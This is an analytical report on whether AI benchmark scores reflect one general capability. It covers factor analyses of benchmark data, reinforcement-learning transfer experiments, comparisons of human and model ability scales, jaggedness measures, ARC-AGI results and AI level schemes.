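| Typical error, in standard deviations | 0.474 | 0.433 |

Compared with using the average, using the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The scores have a variance of 1, so the three factors explained 3.7 percentage points more of the variance. The error fell on all four benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. Using two, four or five factors also reduced the error, by 0.021, 0.058 and 0.059 respectively.

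#### Why the two tests disagree

The structural test, parallel analysis, found one dimension, while the predictive test found useful information beyond an overall average. Both results can be correct, because parallel analysis requires a second dimension to be much stronger before counting it. The second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.57. The first accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, which left 2.47 for the other 11, so the second would have needed almost two-thirds of the remainder.

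The example with six knowledge and six reasoning benchmarks also has a real second ability that the predictive test detects and the structural test usually misses. With 96 models, its second eigenvalue of 1.30 would usually fail parallel analysis. But the average of the other 11 benchmarks explains 77% of the variance in a held-out reasoning benchmark, while separate averages for knowledge and reasoning explain 88%.

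The predictive test is also more sensitive because it compares two predictions for the same models. If a model is unusually hard to predict, both predictions will have large errors, and most of that variation cancels when Zhu subtracts one error from the other. The test can therefore detect a small but consistent improvement.

#### How far to trust the predictive result

Zhu obtained the gain of 0.037 with ridge regression, which fits a linear formula and penalises large weights. Another linear method gave a gain of 0.036. The three factors instead increased the mean squared error with two methods based on decision trees, which group models by whether each score is above or below some cut-off. The increase was 0.23 with a random forest and 0.18 with gradient boosting.

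The linear methods are more credible here because they made smaller errors than the tree methods with either set of inputs, and trees often do badly with several inputs and only 96 cases. But the plan didn't specify a method, and Zhu chose ridge regression as the main result only afterward. The finding would be more convincing if it held in new data with the method fixed beforehand.

Even if it holds, it isn't evidence of a separate economic ability. The three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average, so the extra information seems to concern the whole set of tests. The 11 benchmarks used for each prediction also included the other three economic ones, so the factors could draw on whatever the four have in common. A direct test, which Zhu did not run, would leave out all four at once or check whether economic benchmarks predict performance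 in real jobs better than academic benchmarks do.

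## Why one dimension accounts for most differences between models

One factor dominates benchmark scores because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This correlation could have several causes. Models might have one ability that raises every score. Larger models with more training compute might be better at many unrelated tasks. Developers might be improving many separate skills at once. Or the people who make and choose benchmarks might favour tests that rank current models in the order people already expect.

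The reason one dimension accounts for most differences between models matters for forecasts. If a single ability underlies the scores, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at tasks nobody has tested. If the skills are separate, developers have to invest in improving each one separately.

### Deep and contingent worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

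The factor formula, score = λ × F + u, fits benchmark scores equally well whether the shared factor F is an ability inside the model or the size of the developer's budget.

DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas language models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Burnham looked for clues in the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis. These are its largest weights:

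| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

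A model has a high value on this component if it is good at agentic tasks, in which it takes many actions in a row, and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. The nickname "Claudiness" comes from a colleague of Burnham's, who looked at the component and said, "it's Claude".

Burnham thinks Anthropic made its models this way on purpose by concentrating on agentic coding, which did not also make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. He counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the component is barely distinguishable from chance, and because filling gaps with scores from similar models may exaggerate traits that related models share. The weakness in mathematics also didn't last. Claude Fable 5.1 scored high on FrontierMath Tier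 4, which could reflect separate work on mathematics or a rise in general ability.

He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to buy such data in a deep world. But its benefits might still spread widely.

The choice of benchmarks could also strengthen the first component. Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them. If every test ranked three models at random, about one test in six would rank them from newest to oldest, since there are six possible orders, and a researcher who kept only those tests would find perfect agreement. Real selection is much weaker, but it also increases agreement between benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues also take the high loadings in their single-factor result as a sign that many benchmarks measure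 the same thing.

One remedy is to give models an unusual test that was not in their training data and see whether the scores correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tests are unusual for it. The picture version of Raven's matrices is perhaps the closest to such a test. Scores on it barely correlated with the benchmark average, but few models took it.

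### Model size as a common cause

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger models tend to score higher on nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, argues that this makes ordinary factor analysis misleading, because the method assumes that scores depend only on latent abilities and error. Psychologists can assume this about people, who have no parameter count. In language models, greater size raises nearly all scores together, and an analysis that omits size will attribute the shared rise to a general ability.

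Kearns therefore put size into the model. Each ability k of a model with n parameters is:

ability_k = w_k × ln(n) + remainder

The weight w_k sets how strongly size affects that ability, and the remainder lets models of the same size differ in it. The abilities determine the score on each task through an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing, such as 50% on a task with two answer options.

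Kearns fitted several versions, each with five factors, to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

| Relation between abilities and scores | Size included | Share of common variance for the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

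The single dominant factor in the first row splits into two large factors and a smaller one in the last row. The largest loads on tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, the second largest on tasks that require common sense or recognizing sarcasm, and the smallest on tracking changes over many steps. Kearns concludes that scale creates the illusion of a general factor.

The middle row doesn't support that conclusion, because the dominant factor had already broken up before size was added to the model. The change of curve caused nearly all of the breakup. Adding size did improve the BIC and a similar measure, the AIC. But the three factors in the last row all rise with size, so a general ability that grows with size could still underlie them.

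In a simpler check in the same thesis, Kearns predicted each task's scores from model size (parameter count) alone, then correlated the residuals across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Training compute might explain more, because it also depends on how much text a model learned from.

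Kearns also tested whether the structured model's abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. They predicted scores more accurately than principal components did on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). The thesis makes no causal claim. Even a perfect correlation with size would be consistent with both the deep and contingent worlds, because a bigger network could have more of one ability or more room for many separate ones.

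### Specialisation beneath the general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the general factor from benchmark scores to look for separate abilities. He used the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond. The first component, which represents the general factor, accounted for 90% of the variance, or 77% after he removed the trend over time. When he subtracted this component from the original scores and correlated the remainders, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average over all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden, in which improving one ability weakens another.

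The negative average is built into the method, however. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component (0.44 to 0.46), so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. The five remainders for each model must then add up to about zero. If each has variance v and each pair has covariance c, the variance of their sum is:

5v + 20c = 0, so c = −v/4

The average correlation is therefore about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Five columns of random numbers would give the same result.

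MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets this pattern as two abilities, one for reasoning and one for carrying out procedures. But GSM8K and HumanEval are also the easier tests, so a single ability could produce the same pattern. As that ability grows, scores on easy tests rise first and level off, and scores on hard tests catch up later, so models in the middle look relatively strong on the easy tests. The second component also failed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 0.35 where it needed 1.48.

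His better evidence for specialisation is that the first component's share of the variance fell over time. It accounted for 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Models within each group are close in age, so their shared improvement over time can't explain much of either figure. But seven models is a very small sample, and the share could also have fallen because the later group had a narrower spread of ability.

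### A general factor without a general ability

Psychologists have debated this about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests all correlate and proposed a general intelligence, g, as the explanation. The first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Krakauer explains that in some theories, g is a statistical summary but not a cause.

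Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling theory in 1916. In his account, the mind has a great many small, independent components, and each test draws on a sample of them. Scores on two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

A case with five skills is enough to show how it works. Suppose the skills are completely unrelated, so a model's level in one reveals nothing about its level in the others. There are five tests, and each adds up four of the skills and leaves out a different one:

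| Test | Skills it uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D, E |
| 2 | A, C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, D, E |
| 4 | A, B, C, E |
| 5 | A, B, C, D |

If five tests each add up four of five independent skills, and each test omits a different skill, then any two tests share three skills. When all the skills vary equally, every pair of tests correlates at 0.75. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, which is 80% of the total variance of 5. A single ability with a loading of √0.75 on every test would produce exactly the same correlations, although no skill in this example affects all five tests.

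When there are very many skills, the expected correlation between two tests equals the share of the skills that each test uses. The average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data would require each benchmark to use about 79% of the skills. That share is high but not absurd for language models, because almost every benchmark requires a model to read a question in English, follow instructions and answer in a set format.

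The mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, starts from separate abilities that help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, for example, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Suppose a system's final level in each of two skills is its own potential for that skill plus half its level in the other:

mathematics = potential for mathematics + 0.5 × coding

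coding = potential for coding + 0.5 × mathematics

If a system's final level in each of two skills equals its potential in that skill plus half its final level in the other, a system with a potential of 10 in mathematics and 4 in coding reaches 16 in mathematics (10 + 6) and 12 in coding (4 + 8). When the two potentials are uncorrelated across systems and have equal variance, the final levels still correlate at 0.8.

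The theories predict different results when someone changes a single skill. In the sampling example, training skill A improves scores on tests 2 to 5 and leaves the score on test 1 unchanged. In the mutualism example, raising the potential for mathematics by 3 raises mathematics by 4 and coding by 2. Every score should rise in Burnham's deep world, while only the score in the trained subject should rise in a purely contingent one.

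### What training in one subject does to others

Developers can run this kind of experiment on a model, which psychologists can hardly do with people. Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded responses more likely.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, and tested every copy on all four. In the logic problems, the model must work out who is lying among people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

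| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **+25.7** | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | **+27.3** | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | **+76.6** | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | **+26.7** |

Training on logic improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, which suggests that the two skills share an underlying ability. But its performance on logic and puzzles improved greatly only when it was trained on them, which suggests that those skills depend on specific training. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, had already included so much mathematics that almost any further training could improve the model's mathematics, but they did not test this.

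Some of the transfer may come from the model learning to finish its answers properly, rather than from better reasoning. The model started at 8% to 11% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which training in any subject could help correct. After mathematics training, it scored 19.6%, still below chance.

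The order of training mattered too. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered this to 25.4%, but a model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. If training could only raise or lower one general ability, mathematics training should not have lowered the science score while improving mathematics.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the broadest transfer, on the task of predicting how a computer environment will respond to an action. Training on command-line sessions alone raised accuracy on those sessions from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 on calls to outside tools. The paper attributes this to the model learning general facts about how environments behave, such as how errors spread. But all four tests involve the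 same kind of prediction, the starting model had no earlier training in it, and the gains appeared within ten training steps, so some of the gains could come from the model quickly becoming familiar with the task.

Transfer between domains also depends on direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum performance, which is more cautious than a measured score, for models trained in one domain and tested in another. Nine of the twelve pairs improved on the original model. Mathematics training helped every other domain, but training on database queries transferred worst of all to mathematics. Mathematics was therefore the best domain to train on, whereas in the experiment by Yang and colleagues it was the easiest to improve by training on other domains.

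*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on open-ended conversation with training on problems that have checkable answers, using the same training method and number of prompts. Training on conversation, with rewards from a model of human preferences, also greatly improved reasoning and coding. Training on checkable problems improved conversation much less.

#### The same training in two different models

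Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and tested both models on 18 benchmarks before and after RL. The table shows the percentage scores on six of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
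| CodeContests | Programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

No single rule about how mathematics transfers to other tasks fits both Qwen and Gemma. On the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and their scores moved in opposite directions on eight. Some of the changes are too small to mean much, but the models' results differ by 16 points on planning and 17 on tool use. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, which may explain part of the difference.

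Fine-tuning Qwen to imitate worked solutions changed its scores less evenly than RL did. It raised the AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, far above what RL achieved, but cut the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 29.4% to 18.8% and the IFEval score from 66.2% to 22.0%. A few other scores fell to exactly 0, which suggests the model had stopped answering in the required form. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that mathematics-only RL preserved a more balanced set of skills than fine-tuning, although RL brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

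Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a theory rather like Thomson's. They assume that a model has a library of reasoning strategies, each suited to some tasks. Training on mathematics makes the model more likely to choose strategies that solve mathematics problems, so tasks that share those strategies improve and tasks that need others get worse. In line with this, Qwen used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question after RL, down from 3.24. The theory doesn't explain everything, since 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

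Much of RL's effect may therefore be to make a model use skills it already has more often. On the benchmark MATH500, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 73.0% to 87.1%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the original model solved 97.8% of the problems and the trained one 96.6%. But on BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

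All of these experiments start from models that have finished pretraining, which is an important limitation when testing whether the general factor is a cause. They measure how easily further training brings out existing skills, but provide much less evidence about whether pretraining built one ability or many. To find that out, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without a subject, such as mathematics, and compare them on everything else.

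## Whether humans and AI systems fit on the same scale

Even if a single ability explained every difference between AI models, people might not fit on the same scale. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on visual puzzles and 50%, 70% and 90% on science questions, so their order is the same on both tests. A person who scores 95% on the puzzles and 30% on the science questions is above all three models on the puzzles and below all three on the science questions. High correlations between benchmarks across models therefore don't justify the assumption, common in popular pictures of AI progress, that a single score can compare models with people.

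### The line from mouse to Einstein

The best-known of these pictures is the horizontal line of intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, describes in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences. A mouse, a chimp, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, but he puts the two close together because their brains have the same parts and may differ only in minor genetic ways.

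*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also used Yudkowsky's comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used it again in a talk quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*. He imagines AI needing many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's and still more to reach the village idiot's. It then passes the most brilliant physicists "a few moments later".

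The blogger Tim Urban drew intelligence as a staircase in *The AI Revolution* (2015). In a passage quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a machine two steps above humans exceeds us in intelligence by as much as we exceed chimpanzees. Another passage, in Kottke's *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), describes an AI that improves itself from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein and then makes ever larger leaps.

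These writers used the picture partly to argue that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives as a reason that biological limits, such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal, have held human brains back. This argument doesn't depend on an exact scale, but there may be less room above us than the diagrams suggest. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks exponentially growing complexity might stop AI at a limit that human intelligence also faces.

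Bostrom and Urban also argued that AI would pass through the human range quickly. This follows from the diagram only if distances on the line match the amount of work developers have to do, and similarity between brains may be a poor guide to that work. It is also unclear how to measure that similarity. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the distance from mouse to Einstein could count as tiny.

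In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander considers the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimp to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimp when measured as a difference (5 against 2), but smaller when measured as a ratio (3 against 5). The same numbers can therefore support either Yudkowsky's line or one that places humans far to the right, just as the choice of units makes AI progress look steady or explosive.

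Games give mixed evidence on how fast AI crosses the human range. Alexander cites data from the researcher Katja Grace showing that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually for decades, but then went from never having beaten a professional to defeating the champion Lee Sedol in about six months.

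One explanation for slow crossings is that a system can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average falls within the human range. Alexander thought the self-driving cars of 2017 had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. In that case, "human level" describes the system's average skill, not its skill at every part of the task. He still found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often. A commenter replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers in fields where both have a chance.

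### Why animals don't form a ladder

The left part of the line also has problems. In *Scala Naturae* (1969), the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised colleagues who compared fish, rats and monkeys as if they were successive stages on the way to humans. Living species are at the ends of separate evolutionary branches, so none is an earlier stage of another.

Abilities also don't rise together from one species to the next. New Caledonian crows may be better than related birds at understanding how to use one tool on another, but they don't outperform those birds on other tests of physical reasoning. Octopuses can learn simple mazes, although they are more closely related to snails than to any animal with a backbone. A commenter on the forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* bets that a chimp would beat an athletic man at choosing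 a good path through the trees.

People outperform chimps at most of the things people care about, so the two can still be roughly ranked. But animals make poor milestones for AI. Bostrom describes mouse-level AI as a system that can find its way through cluttered surroundings as well as a mouse. A program that only reads and writes text could draft a contract without being able to do this.

### Measurement invariance

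Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to two groups of people. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same expected score on every question, whichever group they belong to. A question that doesn't meet this condition shows differential item functioning. An arithmetic question about cricket scores, for example, may be harder for American pupils than for English pupils who are equally good at arithmetic. A lower average score in one group doesn't prove that a question is unfair, because that group may be weaker at arithmetic.

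The ECI's formula, σ(α(C − D)), gives an exact version of this condition. People and AI models fit on one scale only if each benchmark has the same difficulty D and slope α for both. The table uses invented difficulties, with every slope set to 1, to show what can go wrong for a person whose true ability is 1.

| | Difficulty for AI | Difficulty for people | Person's expected score | Ability estimated from the AI difficulty |
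|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 2 | −1 | 88% | 4 |
| Science questions | 0 | 3 | 12% | −2 |

The puzzles make the person look much more capable than they are, and the science questions much less. Adding more puzzles of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

To detect differential item functioning, researchers usually need anchors, which are questions they have reason to think are equally hard for both groups. If every benchmark were 3 units harder for people than for AI, the scores would be the same as if people were 3 units less capable. Benchmarks that could serve as anchors between people and language models are hard to identify because the two arrive at their answers so differently.

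The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that tests designed for people, such as the bar exam, assume that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet. A question that requires reasoning from a law student may require only recall from a model. Irrelevant details that people can easily ignore may also make a question harder for AI. Researchers at Apple added such details to simple word problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse, though newer models may not.

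The same instruction is sometimes a different task for a model than for a person. In the forum post, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. Language models process text as tokens, chunks that don't always correspond to words, so a commenter compared the task to asking someone to talk until they have said 269 words beginning with the letter T.

*Jagged Intelligence* also claims that being good at one skill often predicts being good at similar skills in humans but not in AI. The evidence across models is against this, since Ilić and Gignac found that test scores correlated more strongly among models than they typically do among people. The claim is more plausible if it is about what we can infer from one score about a single model. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, but we can't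 assume the same of a model.

### Human tiers on the Epoch scale

A comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that the index had no human baseline. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added one. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into tiers and entered each tier into Ho and colleagues' data as if it were another model.

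| Tier | Capability | Scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, TriviaQA 79.7%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

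On this scale, domain experts score the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data with a score of 2.81, falls between individual experts and a committee of experts. The lab forecast that models would reach the top tier by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

The tiers came out in this order only after the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because people find those 8 easy and AI has found them hard. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Researchers have mostly tested average people on common-sense questions, which rate as difficult on a scale fitted to AI scores, and experts on hard science.

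The lab thinks the anomaly probably arises because nobody has published average people's scores on the hardest benchmarks. When it filled in the missing scores with its own estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans, though average humans still ranked higher than they should. But the formula is meant to compare test-takers who took different tests, so if each benchmark were as hard for people as for AI, missing scores would make the estimates less certain without consistently favouring average people over experts. We should therefore expect this anomaly if measurement invariance fails.

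Leaving out the benchmarks on which people and AI systems differ most makes the remaining benchmarks fit a single scale better, whether or not people belong on it. The sensible order of the tiers is therefore weak evidence that people belong on the scale.

The human data are also sparse. The top tier depends on just two scores, one from a top player on GeoBench and one from a mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), reclassifies the mathematician as a domain expert. It also uses the MMLU score that represented domain experts in March to represent top high-school students.

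According to the follow-up, most humans score nearly perfectly on VPCT and on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models do the opposite. Its table shows a less extreme contrast, with average people scoring 77% on ARC-AGI and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. The scores close to 100% on these puzzles come from science and engineering graduates and from panels, which can get credit for puzzles that only some members solved. The human score on VPCT comes from three volunteers.

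The people who scored near chance on GPQA Diamond had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields. They scored 22%, while guessing would give about 25%. The table has no GPQA score for average people, who would presumably do no better. The contrast was still large enough that the lab again left the benchmarks that are easy for humans out of its one-dimensional fit, and built a second model with four separate skills.

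### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers can also compare a model with people one task at a time and measure how uneven the results are. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do this. They work at Google DeepMind. For each task, their method takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the standard deviation σ of human scores:

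z = (x − μ)/σ

A z of 2 means the model scores two standard deviations above the average person. The method limits every z to a range such as −3 to 3 so one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks, the 15-question AIME 2025 mathematics exam and the visual puzzles of the original ARC-AGI.

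| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini improved more on the puzzles than on mathematics, where it already had nearly full marks.

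That example also shows some problems with the index. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and so a J of 0.47, though it would have shown no weakness on either test. The limit on z can instead hide unevenness. A model 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 above them on another would get a z of 3 on both, and so a J of 0. If models move far above people on every task, and the tests can measure this, J will fall to 0 however uneven their abilities remain.

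The results also depend on which people set the baseline. The AIME average comes from strong mathematics students. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary adults would raise its z-score in mathematics, and J could then be as high as 2.01. On ARC-AGI, Gemini 3 Pro's 75% is above the human average that Morris and colleagues use but below the 77% in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's data.

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A model has a J of 0 if it is above or below people by the same amount on every task, so the average human profile is smooth by definition. If researchers used the average model as the baseline instead, the human profile would be jagged, with a peak in visual puzzles and a deep valley in recalling facts.

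### How long the gaps have lasted

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends a single scale with an analogy from the parody "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". Size has no single measure either, since one object can be taller than another but lighter, yet a cargo ship is larger than a person by any ordinary measure. Similarly, once AI is ahead of people on every task, it will rank higher however the tasks are weighted.

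On the two tests that Morris and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro is above the human average overall only if the puzzles count for less than about two-thirds of the total. Gemini 3 Pro is above the average on both tests, so it is ahead whatever the weights. A single scale works well when AI is worse than people at everything or better at everything, which leaves the question of how long the period in between lasts. One commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years.

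Some gaps have closed very quickly. Another commenter on that post asked OpenAI's o3 to write exactly 269 words, and it did. The post also listed the video game Pokémon as a task that Gemini had failed, but its author later corrected this because Gemini had finished the game.

The ARC-AGI tests allow a more systematic check, because their makers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The first version appeared in 2019, and AI took about five years to reach the average person's score. On ARC-AGI-2, AI's score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, well above the average person's 60% but below the human panel's result of nearly 100%.

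ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, although this doesn't tell us what an average person would score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that the best model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it gives two results for Astra from the same day. They differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test:

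| Harness | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, designed to be neutral between providers | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

The 37-point gap comes from the harness, software that helps Astra keep track of earlier moves, not from progress over time. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. The 99.9% figure is relevant to what a complete AI system can do, since it describes Astra and the harness together. Even the lower figure is a large rise from 0.50% in about six months.

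These results support the idea that gaps close fast, at least on tests that attract developers' attention. But new gaps have kept appearing. In July 2026, when AI had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 still failed most of ARC-AGI-3. Test-makers look for weaknesses, so finding another one doesn't show that such weaknesses are common. A commenter on AGI Friday's post expects that AI systems will always do some things that look very dumb to us, however skilled they become, but that they may learn to avoid the tasks they are bad at.

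An AI system's remaining weaknesses can matter more than its average score suggests. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, models passed domain experts in 2025, but a commenter objected that domain experts are still employable. The lab warns that its benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and long iterative work of real jobs. If a job depends on one task that AI can't do, a system that outperforms people on all the other tasks still can't replace the worker.

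## How level schemes divide AI progress into stages

Anyone who designs a level scheme has to decide what each level requires and who judges whether a system has reached it. They also have to decide how to rate a system that outperforms people at most tasks but fails at an essential one, since it doesn't clearly belong at any level. The table compares two well-known AI schemes with the levels of driving automation, which served as a model for Google DeepMind's scheme.

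| Level | Driving automation | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | No AI | – |
| 1 | The car helps with steering or speed | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Chatbots |
| 2 | The car controls both, and the driver supervises | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners |
| 3 | The car drives under set conditions, and a person takes over on request | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents |
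| 4 | The car drives under set conditions and needs nobody to take over | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Innovators |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere a person could | Superhuman: better than all people | Organizations |

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published the driving levels in 2014. They describe how a car and its driver divide the work, and are a poor measure of how well the car drives. A car that steers very well but needs constant supervision is at level 2, while a slow shuttle that needs no driver on a fixed route is at level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the system to be used.

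The standard handles uneven abilities by rating each feature separately. One car can have a level 3 feature for motorways and a level 2 feature for city streets, without needing a single overall level. SAE's 2014 summary also stated that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction.

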